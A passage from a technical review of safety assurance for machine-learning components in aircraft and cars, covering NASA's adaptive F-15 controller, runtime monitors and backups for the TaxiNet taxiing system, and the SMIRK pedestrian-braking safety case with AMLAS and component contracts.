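where R sets how much each input counts. If bᵀRb is 9, for instance, the network learns at a tenth of its normal speed. Finally, the designers multiplied every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, so that unused weights faded. With a factor of 0.999, for example, a weight would halve in about 9 seconds if nothing renewed it. This keeps the weights small but also makes the network forget useful corrections in calm flight, and it does not guarantee that the weights settle on the right values.

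The aircraft flew better with the redesigned network. In rapid banks from side to side with the left stabilator jammed, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second with no network, about the same or worse with the original network, and 7 with the redesigned one. The average ratings for precise formation flying, where lower is better, were 4 with no network, 5 with the original and 3 with the redesign. This is good evidence that the redesign fixed a specific fault, but weaker evidence about damage in general. Pilots cannot repeat a manoeuvre exactly, and Burken and colleagues say a definitive rating would need more data.

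NASA planned to continue this work on an F/A-18 fighter, tail number 853. Bosworth's slides propose running the adaptive software on several redundant processors and giving the controller direct measurements of structural load. These changes would address two weaknesses of the F-15 design, whose network ran on one processor and learned without any measure of stress on the airframe.

Researchers still study the kind of actuator speed limit that affected the X-15. Marino and Sodja (2026), in *Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems*, report that such limits can destabilise a control loop and describe the combined effect of speed and acceleration limits as largely unexplored. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) presents an adaptive controller that handles limits on both the size and the speed of a control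 surface's movement. A filter keeps commands within those limits, but it adds lag that the controller must overcome.

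## A taxiing aircraft with a runtime monitor and a backup

The limiter on NASA's F-15 restricted the size and growth of the network's commands without checking where the aircraft was going. That check is possible on a runway, because conventional instruments can measure whether an aircraft is drifting towards the edge. Many researchers have studied this kind of check on TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA.

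TaxiNet steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. A camera on the right wing faces forward, and a neural network estimates two quantities from each image: how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline, and the angle between its nose and the centreline. The network is a frozen model. A conventional controller converts its estimates into a steering angle. *SAVER* (2024), which models a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second, gives the rule as

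φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where p is the offset in metres, θ is the heading error in degrees and φ is the steering angle. An aircraft 5 metres off the centreline and pointing 10 degrees further away from it therefore steers 8.1 degrees back. But if the network mistakenly reports zero for both, the controller steers straight ahead and the aircraft keeps heading for the edge.

The accident to prevent is a runway excursion, in which the aircraft leaves the side of the runway. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) defines the hazard as an offset beyond the allowed limit, and considers an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk. A controller fault or centreline markings that the camera cannot detect could cause the hazard.

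### When the backup must take over

*Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* traces runtime assurance to Simplex, a design that Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto worked on at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s and 2000s. An unproven controller runs the system most of the time. A monitor watches the system's state and, when necessary, switches control to a simpler backup that engineers have verified. The safety argument then depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup.

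The unproven controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) begins with a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, so the backup must be able to act alone.

The monitor also has to switch to the backup early enough. A state is recoverable if the backup, starting from that state, would keep the system safe from then on. An aircraft one metre inside the runway edge and moving quickly outwards is still safe, but it is not recoverable. At each check, the monitor may let the unproven controller continue only if every state the system could reach before the backup could next take over is recoverable.

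If a check fails, the system will still be in a recoverable state when the backup takes over, because the previous check succeeded. The backup will then keep the system safe. This holds whatever the unproven controller computes, provided that the system started in a recoverable state and the monitor has correct information about where the system is and how it can move.

For a taxiing aircraft, let the backup straighten the wheels and brake. At speed v, with reaction time τ and deceleration a, the aircraft travels vτ before the brakes act and v²/2a while they slow it down. If it points θ degrees away from the centreline, the sideways part of that distance is the total multiplied by sin θ. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) puts the runway edge 10 metres from the centreline, so the latest offset at which the backup can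 take over is

p = 10 − (vτ + v²/2a) sin θ

The table uses a reaction time of 1 second, a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared and a heading error of 10 degrees.

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Sideways movement | Latest offset for switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s | 2.5 m | 3.1 m | 1.0 m | 9.0 m |
| 5 m/s | 5.0 m | 12.5 m | 3.0 m | 7.0 m |
| 7.5 m/s | 7.5 m | 28.1 m | 6.2 m | 3.8 m |
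| 12.9 m/s (25 knots) | 12.9 m | 82.7 m | 16.6 m | none |

At 25 knots with a heading error of 6 degrees, the aircraft would leave the runway even if it started on the centreline, so the monitor would have to intervene before the error grew that large. If a wet surface halves the deceleration, the largest offset from the centreline at which the monitor can still intervene in time at 5 metres per second falls from 7.0 to 4.8 metres.

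These figures are still based on a heading that stays at 10 degrees during the reaction time, but a faulty component may be turning the aircraft the wrong way. The aircraft in *GUARDIAN* (2026) has 5 metres between its front and back wheels and can steer by up to 12 degrees. At 5 metres per second, steering fully the wrong way would turn it another 12 degrees in one second. It would then move 1.4 metres sideways before braking and 4.7 metres during braking, so the monitor would have to switch at 3.9 metres instead of 7.0. If the monitor's own position estimate could be wrong by a metre, it would have to switch at 2.9 metres. A tighter limit on the component's steering authority would restore some of the lost distance.

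The system in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) blends the operator's commands with safe ones, changing them as little as it can, instead of switching outright to a backup. In flight tests on an F-16, it supervised a human pilot and enforced limits on g-forces, altitude and where the aircraft could fly. These tests are good evidence that runtime assurance works on a real, fast aircraft, at least for limits on quantities that its instruments measure directly.

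### Monitors around a badly trained network

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how a project at Collins Aerospace applied this design to TaxiNet. Aviation rules require evidence that software does what its requirements state and nothing else. Engineers usually get part of that evidence by tracing code to requirements. They cannot do this for a network such as the one in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), which has more than two million trained parameters.

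The project instead paired the network with monitors that estimate the aircraft's offset by conventional means. The preferred one adds up velocity measurements from GPS. If GPS is unavailable or less accurate, a computer vision program finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns. If neither works, an inertial monitor calculates the offset from acceleration. It comes last because its errors grow quickly. An accelerometer that reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high produces an error of 4.5 metres after 30 seconds.

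One program selects the most reliable estimate, and another commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt, depending on where it is and where it would stop. The project generated both programs from formal specifications, along with proofs that the programs meet them. Slowing down is often better than halting because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and allows time for the network's output to become accurate again. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data and helps the aircraft resume after a temporary stop.

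To test the design, the project trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 16:00, then trained another on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that the design can handle a defect its designers planted, but not how often it would miss one they hadn't expected.

### Where the network failed

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used a flight simulator to look for unplanned failures. Boeing gave them a trained network without describing its training images. Each 30-second run had its own starting position, heading, cloud type, rainfall and time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and pointed up to 30 degrees away from it. To pass, it had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in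 the first 10 seconds and stay there.

The aircraft passed 55.2 per cent of about 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. When the researchers repeated failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft always passed, so the steering controller had not caused the failures.

The failures clustered in particular conditions. The aircraft did badly in the early morning. It typically veered off completely about 1,450 metres along the runway, where a crossing runway hides the markings. Its performance was erratic on clear afternoons, and the researchers suspected the aircraft's shadow, which moves across the image after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

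Retraining on more varied images raised the pass rate to 82 per cent. A version trained with extra images from the intersection and the start of the runway passed 86 per cent of runs and left the runway in 0.5 per cent, but did worse than the other retrained networks elsewhere on the runway. When the researchers further trained the network that had passed 82 per cent of runs, adding intersection images, its pass rate fell to 73 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that repairs to ordinary software can also make it worse. Fremont and colleagues call a 14 per cent failure rate clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

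### Calculating the risk of the whole loop

This kind of search finds failures, but the failure rate it measures depends on the starting conditions the researchers chose. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, instead calculated the probability of failure in a simplified model. They divided the offset into five classes, from far left to far right, and the heading into three. They replaced the camera and network with a table of how often the network confused one class with another on 11,108 images. At each step, the model draws an estimate from the table, the controller steers straight, left or right, and the aircraft moves to a new class. A program adds up the probabilities of every sequence in which the aircraft goes more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees.

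Suppose the aircraft is far to the right and pointing right, so that going straight would take it off the taxiway. The controller goes straight if the network classifies the aircraft as in the centre and pointing straight ahead (0.240 × 0.377 = 0.091), or as on the right and pointing left (0.760 × 0.107 = 0.081). The total chance of leaving the taxiway at the next step is therefore 17 per cent. The mirror-image calculation on the left gives only 1.6 per cent, because the network recognises a left-pointing aircraft much more reliably. An average accuracy figure would not show this difference. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain it.

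They also tested a monitor that reads the activity of neurons inside the network and rejects an image if the pattern matches one that accompanied large errors in earlier tests. The system then takes another image, and aborts after ten rejections in a row. The monitor accepted 82.1 per cent of the images. The network classified the offset correctly in 65.8 per cent of the accepted images, compared with 62.4 per cent of all images, and the heading in 76 per cent, compared with 70. In the example on the right, the chance of leaving the taxiway falls from 17 to 11 per cent.

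The monitor helps, but by these figures it accepts roughly three-quarters of the images whose offset class the network gets wrong. This measure is a little harsh, because the monitor's designers built it to catch errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees, not wrong classes.

The calculated probability of an abort, around one in a million, is less convincing. The model treats each image as an independent draw, but shadows persist between images, so a shadow that makes the monitor reject one image will probably make it reject the next nine. The analysis also assumes that the images in service come from the same distribution as the test images.

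### Guarantees that allow for uncertain perception

These studies are three to six years old, and their numbers come from an early prototype. More recent work has focused on guarantees that hold even when the network's error rates are uncertain.

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) make the network return a set of possible positions instead of one. They use test images to work out how large the set must be to contain the true position with a given probability, such as 99 per cent. A shield, a monitor that blocks individual actions, then allows only actions that are safe for every position in the set.

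They also prove a bound on accumulated risk for the simpler case in which perception is perfect. If each permitted action carries a risk of at most λ, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.001, this bound reaches 63 per cent after 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds at ten steps per second. Guaranteeing a low risk over many steps therefore requires a very small λ.

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. A new controller may take the aircraft to positions that were rare in the test data, which can invalidate the probability attached to the 2025 shield's sets even if the network's accuracy at each position is unchanged. New weather or lighting may change that accuracy. Scarbro and Mangal estimate error rates separately for each position, so a new controller does not affect them, and put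 an interval around each rate. In the data from Păsăreanu and colleagues, for example, the network recognised a far-left position in 101 of 398 images, or 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 21 to 30 per cent.

The shield permits an action only if it is likely enough to be safe at every error rate within the intervals. The guarantee holds only if the true error rates in service are within those intervals. More test images would narrow the intervals but would not show that the rates stay the same in evening light. The version with the full guarantee was too slow for the largest test problems, and a faster version based on sampling does not have the same guarantee.

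Worst-case analysis does not use error rates. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* calculates the starting states from which the aircraft stays on the runway for every perception error up to a chosen size. Allowing larger errors leaves fewer such states, and someone still has to justify the chosen size. In *GUARDIAN*, small deliberate changes to the network's input push an aircraft without a safety filter beyond its limit. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a learned model of the images it might produce, so its conclusions also depend on how accurate that model is.

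The Simplex design is still in use. Zheng and colleagues place it beneath systems that contain language and vision models, with a verified controller ready to take over.

### What each kind of monitor can miss

Cofer distinguishes monitors by what they watch: the component's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs or the state of the whole system.

Input monitors, including newer ones that use language models, look for unfamiliar data, which is only an indirect sign of trouble. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, explains that the correct answers are often unavailable in operation, so monitors track changes in the data instead. But a network may handle a strange image well and a familiar-looking one badly. Monitors of the network's internal activity have a similar weakness, as the TaxiNet example shows.

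Output monitors check for values that are impossible, inconsistent or outside the range the rest of the system can tolerate. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* presents a way to derive the conditions for these checks automatically. An accurate output can be dangerous too. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, describe a lane-keeping network whose training data did not include removed lane markings. The network may correctly measure the distance to an old marking, which a check on accuracy would pass, and so steer the car into the neighbouring lane.

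Monitoring the state of the whole system catches a drift towards the runway edge whatever its cause. However, it detects the problem only once the aircraft has started to drift, so the switching rule has to leave more room.

### Why failure rates do not simply multiply

Suppose the learned component makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 demands, and the monitor misses one error in 100. If the two failures are independent, an error gets through once in 100,000 demands. The correct formula is

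P(undetected error) = P(error) × P(monitor misses it, given the error)

The second probability applies to the errors the component actually makes, but engineers may have measured it on different errors. Suppose 1 per cent of demands are hard, perhaps because of a shadow or a runway intersection. The component errs in 10 per cent of the hard cases and never in the others, so it errs once in 1,000 demands overall. If engineers test the monitor by inserting artificial errors evenly across all demands, and it misses half of them in hard cases and 0.5 per cent elsewhere, its measured miss rate is about 1 in 100.

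Both measurements are right, but every real error happens in a hard case, where the monitor misses half of the errors. The actual rate of undetected errors is therefore 1 in 2,000, fifty times the estimate that assumes independence.

The monitor also does not save much testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 real errors, testers need to see it detect about 300 real errors without missing any. At one error per 1,000 demands, that takes about 300,000 demands, the same number they would need to test the 1 in 100,000 claim directly. A simulator can produce errors faster, but only the kinds it represents.

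Sharing a sensor makes joint failures more likely. In Cofer's design, the network and the computer vision monitor both depend on the camera, so an intersection that hides the markings could make both fail. GPS does not depend on the camera, but the design uses the vision estimate to reset the GPS position, and starts the inertial monitor from the better of the two estimates. If the vision estimate is off by 3 metres at a reset, all three monitors could be wrong by 3 metres in the same direction, even though they use different algorithms and instruments.

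### False alarms and systems that cannot stop

False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when a monitor is fairly accurate. Suppose it catches 99 per cent of errors and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of error-free demands. Over 100,000 demands there are 100 errors, so the monitor raises 99 correct alarms and, on the other 99,900 demands, 999 false ones. A less sensitive monitor would interrupt less often but miss more errors. Stopping is also risky, because an aircraft standing on an active runway may be in the way of one that is landing.

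Some systems have no safe way to stop. Braking is a suitable backup during take-off only while enough runway remains. After that the aircraft has to fly, so the backup must be another way of flying, such as the conventional control laws on NASA's F-15. A shield can also reach what Scarbro and colleagues call a stuck state, in which it permits no action. They suggest ending autonomous operation there, which works only if a person or another system can take over in time. The time available matters as much as the backup, because a recoverable state may become unrecoverable before a slow monitor or approval finishes.

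### How far to trust a learned guard

Bloomfield and Rushby argue for conventional backups largely because different learned systems may fail in the same situations. They see no feasible way to confirm that two systems fail independently and no strong reason to expect it, since some situations are hard for every system. They would therefore use different learned systems together to reduce how often the backup has to act, but base the main safety claim on the backup itself. The backup would use no machine learning, either to perceive the world or to choose an action, so that engineers could assure it by established methods.

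Nuclear power stations have a similar arrangement. One system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range without stopping it, and a shutdown system stops it if it breaks safety limits. The safety guarantee comes from the shutdown system, while the limitation system makes expensive shutdowns rarer. The equivalent for TaxiNet would be to base the safety claim on an independently checked GPS position and the brakes, and use the camera-based monitors to avoid unnecessary stops.

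The main objection is that a conventional backup may be too crude. A guard with learned perception could detect danger sooner and respond more gently. Bloomfield and Rushby take this objection seriously and suggest several simple backups, each suited to a narrow range of conditions, with a detector to choose between them. The detector would also need assurance. They also mention an argument for crude backups, which is that only a few responses, such as braking or swerving, remain just before an accident, so the guard may not need to determine how the danger arose.

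Other researchers would rather make the learned component trustworthy through better training, testing and analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome such work but do not consider it sufficient for strong assurance. They argue that methods that guarantee a network's output will not change under small disturbances still work only for fairly simple systems, and that a stable output can be wrong. The shields of 2025 and 2026 are a compromise because they rely on learned perception but explicitly account for its errors. They seem useful for reducing demands on a backup, but not for replacing it where the error rates may change in service.

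Cofer raises a more practical doubt about whether the monitor and backup can be easier to verify than the component they guard. For TaxiNet they probably can, because the centreline does not move, GPS can measure the aircraft's position without interpreting an image, and the brakes are a well-understood backup. A car that has to avoid pedestrians also has brakes, but it has no conventional instrument that reliably locates pedestrians.

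## A modular safety case for pedestrian emergency braking

Without such an instrument, part of the safety argument for a car has to rest on the learned component itself. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one such argument in full, published together with the software, images and test records. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator, and its learned component is a frozen model. The team of Swedish researchers and companies warns against ever using it in a real vehicle.

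### How SMIRK decides to brake

A radar tracks objects ahead of the car but cannot distinguish people from other objects. When the car is less than four seconds from hitting an object, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to a neural network called YOLOv5, which draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. Another network checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

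The operating conditions are deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in daylight and clear weather. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

### From the hazard to a percentage

The team identified two hazards. Missing a pedestrian is very likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking, or braking for something that is not a pedestrian, can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. To address both hazards, the team set one vehicle-level requirement that SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

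For the missed-pedestrian hazard, this requires the component to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar reports less than four seconds to impact. No network can do that every time, so the next level of requirements sets measurable limits. The component may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres. It must also detect at least 93 per cent within 80 metres, roughly the distance a car travels in four seconds at 70 km/h.

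The step from "all" to 7 per cent is the weakest in the chain. Borg and colleagues adapted their limits from earlier research and confirmed by experiment that the limits worked for SMIRK, but they did not derive them from an acceptable number of accidents.

### From the percentage to the data

The safety case links the 7 per cent limit to a requirement that the images include every type of pedestrian in the operating conditions. The simulator's catalogue had eight types: six adults in casual or business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The team ran 616 scenarios with each, varying the person's speed, direction and distance. They ran another 100 scenarios with cones, cubes and other simple shapes.

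They then divided the people among three data sets. The developers trained the detector on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and tested it on another man and woman. For the final verification, engineers who had not developed the model used a woman in business clothes, the child and the construction worker. None of these three people appeared in the other data sets, which made the test more demanding.

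### What the tests found

The verification set contained 208,884 images. A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the detector's box and the true box was at least half of the area they covered together, so a badly drawn box around a distant child counts as a false detection, although braking would be the right response.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar images |
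|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component with the check meets every requirement. But their written requirement is that 99 per cent of sequences contain no more than one miss, and in their results they allow 3 per cent to fail. They do not explain the difference. Under the written limit, the detector alone fails the false-detection requirement and the component with the check fails the sequence requirement, so neither meets all four.

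The sequence results also show that misses come in runs, so the next image often does not correct them. With the check, the component misses about 2 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres. If misses were independent, about 0.4 per cent of five-image sequences would contain two or more, but the measured rate is six times higher.

The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, distance, direction and speed to cover every pair of values. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. Although SMIRK detected the pedestrian and braked as early as it could, the car hit them at almost full speed.

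SMIRK also braked in all 25 scenarios when the team varied the numbers randomly by up to 10 per cent, and it never braked for a simple shape. Even if these 50 pedestrian runs were a random sample of the operating conditions, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake in at most about 6 per cent of cases.

### The check that rejected a construction worker

The check for unfamiliar images uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The rebuilt version is fairly accurate if the image resembles those the network was trained on, and less accurate otherwise. SMIRK rejects an image if the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version exceeds 0.004.

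The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This worked well for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but the background obscured the differences between a person and a cone. The team then gave it only the part of the image inside the detector's box, which probably makes it worse at detecting when the car has left its operating conditions.

Within 80 metres, the check cut false detections from 330 to 23 and rejected every simple shape. It also raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. The published breakdown, which covers all distances, shows who they were:

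| Person in the verification images | Misses by the detector alone | Misses with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Most misses of the child occurred more than 80 metres away, outside the range the requirements cover. The construction worker accounts for over 90% of the additional misses, all of which were within 50 metres. The detector recognised him, but the check rejected him, most likely because nobody in its training images wore work clothes.

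All three people went through the same scenarios, so each accounts for about a third of the images. On that basis, the component misses the construction worker about 9 per cent of the time within 50 metres. This exceeds the 7 per cent limit, which the component meets only on average. Borg and colleagues examined children as the most difficult group and showed that the component met its limits for them, but did not discuss the construction worker. The full image collection included every type of pedestrian, as the data requirement specified, but the part used to train the check did not.

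The team's policy of "once an anomaly, always an anomaly" makes such rejections more serious, because SMIRK ignores a rejected object from then on, whatever later images contain. The sequence requirement allows an occasional miss because later images can correct it, but this policy prevents that correction. The policy reduces ghost braking but leaves the driver to brake, which is safe only if the driver is paying attention.

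### What the simulator leaves out

The simulator contains only scripted objects, and the only ones that weren't pedestrians were five simple shapes. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how SMIRK would respond to a deer, a road sign or a scarecrow. All pedestrians had the same radar signature, and the five shapes shared a simple one. Borg and colleagues accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. In earlier work, they found that very similar scenarios could produce considerably different results when run in two different simulators.

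They expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to a real car, but think the work on data and deployment would change most. Much of the evidence in the safety case comes from those two areas, so a carmaker could reuse the structure of the argument more easily than the evidence for it.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method's six stages using an imaginary car that must obey stop signs.

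1. **Scope.** Engineers define the component's role, its surroundings and the safety requirements it must meet. They start from the number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles that would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then consider how many signs the car will pass and how many images it will get of each. In the example, the component must detect a sign in 95 per cent of images within 80 metres. SMIRK's limits lack this kind of derivation.
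2. **Requirements.** The team translates the safety requirements into measures that suit machine learning. These must cover both performance and robustness, meaning that performance holds up in conditions such as rain, fog and glare. Experts or simulations then check that the translation has kept the original intent.
3. **Data.** The images must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The imaginary team has images from Germany, so it removes signs that British roads do not have, and it adds synthetic images because there are too few of heavy rain.
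4. **Learning.** Developers train several candidate models, record the reason for each decision and test the candidates on data kept aside for this purpose. If several meet the requirements, the developers choose the best balance between missed signs and false detections.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the chosen model on data that had no part in its development, including deliberately difficult cases. For smaller networks, mathematical proof can sometimes add evidence.
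6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model on its real hardware, test it again and plan how to monitor it. A smaller computer may require less precise weights, for example, which can make the model less accurate.

After verification, the team often has to return to an earlier stage. The results for the construction worker, for instance, would be a reason to return to the data stage.

AMLAS covers only the learned component, so users need other methods to assure the safety of the whole vehicle. AMLAS also applies mainly to models trained on labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues say that language models are not their main concern. They leave open how to choose precise measures, justify the criteria for data and monitor the component in use.

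### How the argument fits together

AMLAS presents its arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram. A goal is a claim, and a strategy explains how smaller claims support it. Other boxes state the context, assumptions and justifications, and a solution is a piece of evidence. AMLAS provides patterns with blanks for each team to fill in. A simplified branch of SMIRK's argument looks like this in words:

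- **Goal:** The component meets its safety requirements in the stated operating conditions.
  - **Assumption:** The hazard analysis led to the right requirements.
  - **Strategy:** Argue separately about missed pedestrians and ghost braking.
    - **Goal:** The component misses at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres.
      - **Solution:** It missed 3.2 per cent in the verification tests.
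      - **Goal:** The test images are adequate.
      - **Goal:** The test platform represents the platform in use.

The last goal is easy to meet for SMIRK, which is meant to run only in the simulator, but it would be one of the hardest to meet for a real car. The diagram clearly shows where support is missing, but not how strong the evidence is.

### A contract for the detector

In a modular safety case, interface contracts connect the components' separate arguments. Engineers check that every assumption in a contract follows from another component's guarantee or from the operating conditions. For example, a detector that guarantees a position error of at most 50 centimetres is accurate enough for braking software that tolerates an error of 1 metre, but not for software that tolerates only 30 centimetres.

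Guarantees about learned components are usually probabilistic. Suppose the detector violates its guarantee in at most a fraction a of encounters, and the braking software fails in at most a fraction b of the encounters where the guarantee holds. The combined failure rate is then at most a + b, even if the failures are not independent. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.002, it is at most 0.012.

In *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, Schuler proposes contracts for the points where learned components pass results to rule-based ones. Each contract has four parts: a description of the data, a versioned set of rules and assumptions, a runtime monitor and a record of decisions. The paper is a plan for a doctoral project that has no results yet, but the structure is useful. The contract below applies this structure to SMIRK's pedestrian component and braking software.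 Terms with an asterisk are invented for illustration, and the others come from Borg and colleagues.

| Part of the contract | Terms |
|---|---|
| Data passed | Whether there is a pedestrian, their position, a confidence score and the result of the familiarity check; the time of the image and the model version* |
| Meaning | "Pedestrian" means an upright adult or child on or near the road, not someone sitting or lying down |
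| Assumptions | The car is within its operating conditions; the camera supplies ten 752 × 480 images per second; the radar has found an object less than four seconds away |
| Guarantees | At most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 m; false detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m; position correct to 50 cm; no more than one miss in 97% of five-image sequences, the level that the tests support |
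| Calibration | Of detections with scores between 0.8 and 0.9, between 80% and 90% contain a pedestrian* |
| Freshness | The image is no more than 0.2 seconds old when the braking software uses the result* |
| Monitor | Checks the familiarity of the image; also checks its age, the light level and the model version* |
| Response to a breach | SMIRK does not brake and leaves the driver in control; the driver receives a warning* |
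| Record | Contract version, checks made, their results and the action taken* |
| Expiry | The guarantees lapse if anyone changes the model, the camera or a threshold, until new tests support them* |

To be useful for safety, the 7 per cent guarantee would also have to apply to each type of pedestrian. The current component could not meet it for the construction worker.

### Keeping the case valid in use

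Changes in a system's surroundings can invalidate its safety case, so engineers may keep updating the case with evidence from operation. They call this a dynamic safety case.

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes deriving monitors from the safety case. Engineers go through the case's assumptions, context and evidence and ask which changes would undermine its argument. If the case for a speech recogniser relies on training data from adults, for example, a monitor should detect children's voices. If a road-sign detector becomes unreliable in fog, a moisture sensor can warn of fog. If a car detects a 30 mph sign while GPS places it on a British motorway, the detection is probably false.

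When a monitor raises an alert, people assess how the change affects the safety case. They may be able to restrict the operating conditions instead of retraining the model. If they do retrain, Picardi and colleagues want them to repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS, rather than all of it as in current practice. The proposal is still a concept, and because retraining has unpredictable effects, it is hard to know which parts are safe to skip.

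Some problems will not trigger any monitor because nobody thought of them. Paterson and colleagues mention a tool that helps diagnose prostate cancer and that, in use, could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The designers had not identified this hazard, so the team had to return to the original hazard analysis.

### Estimating performance by situation

The overall failure rate can also rise because people start using the system in different places or weather. Suppose a detector fails in 0.001 of encounters in clear daylight, 0.005 at night and 0.02 in rain, and that these situations make up 70, 20 and 10 per cent of driving. The overall rate is

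0.7 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0037

If the mix changes to 40, 20 and 40 per cent, the rate becomes

0.4 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.005 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.0094

The same detector now fails two and a half times as often. A contract that guaranteed only the original average failure rate would no longer hold, but one with a separate guarantee for each situation would still hold.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, developed a method for estimating such rates. They divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and count a component's successes r and failures s in each. The data can come from tests or from running the component in shadow mode, in which it processes live data but controls nothing. They then calculate

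belief = r / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

expected success rate = belief + ½ × uncertainty

The ½ reflects a starting assumption that success and failure are equally likely, and engineers can change this assumption. If a failure occurs when the system is 80 per cent sure that it is raining, the system adds 0.8 of a failure to the total for rain and 0.2 to the total for dry weather.

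In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 cycles. Herd and colleagues then tested a YOLOv12 object detector on 10,000 road images. Their results for people were:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
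| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure does not show the poor result in fog. That result is based on only 22 people, but a 95 per cent interval from those counts runs from about 10 to 44 per cent, well below the overall rate. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because several of the 22 may have been in the same image.

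When Herd and colleagues combined the situations again, the average was still 65.3 per cent, but the uncertainty was 21 times as large as in the simple total. The average did not change because the same images supplied both the detection rates and the mix of situations. The experiment therefore did not test a change in driving conditions like the one in the example above.

The method is meant to let one component's guarantees support another's assumptions, but Herd and colleagues tested it only on single components and leave combining them for later work. The number of situations can also become too large for the test data. Ten factors with three values each would give 59,049 situations, more than twice the number of people in the test images. The method counts missing a distant, half-hidden person the same as missing one directly ahead. It also never discounts old evidence, so a component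 may keep a good score for some time after it gets worse.

### What contracts can leave out

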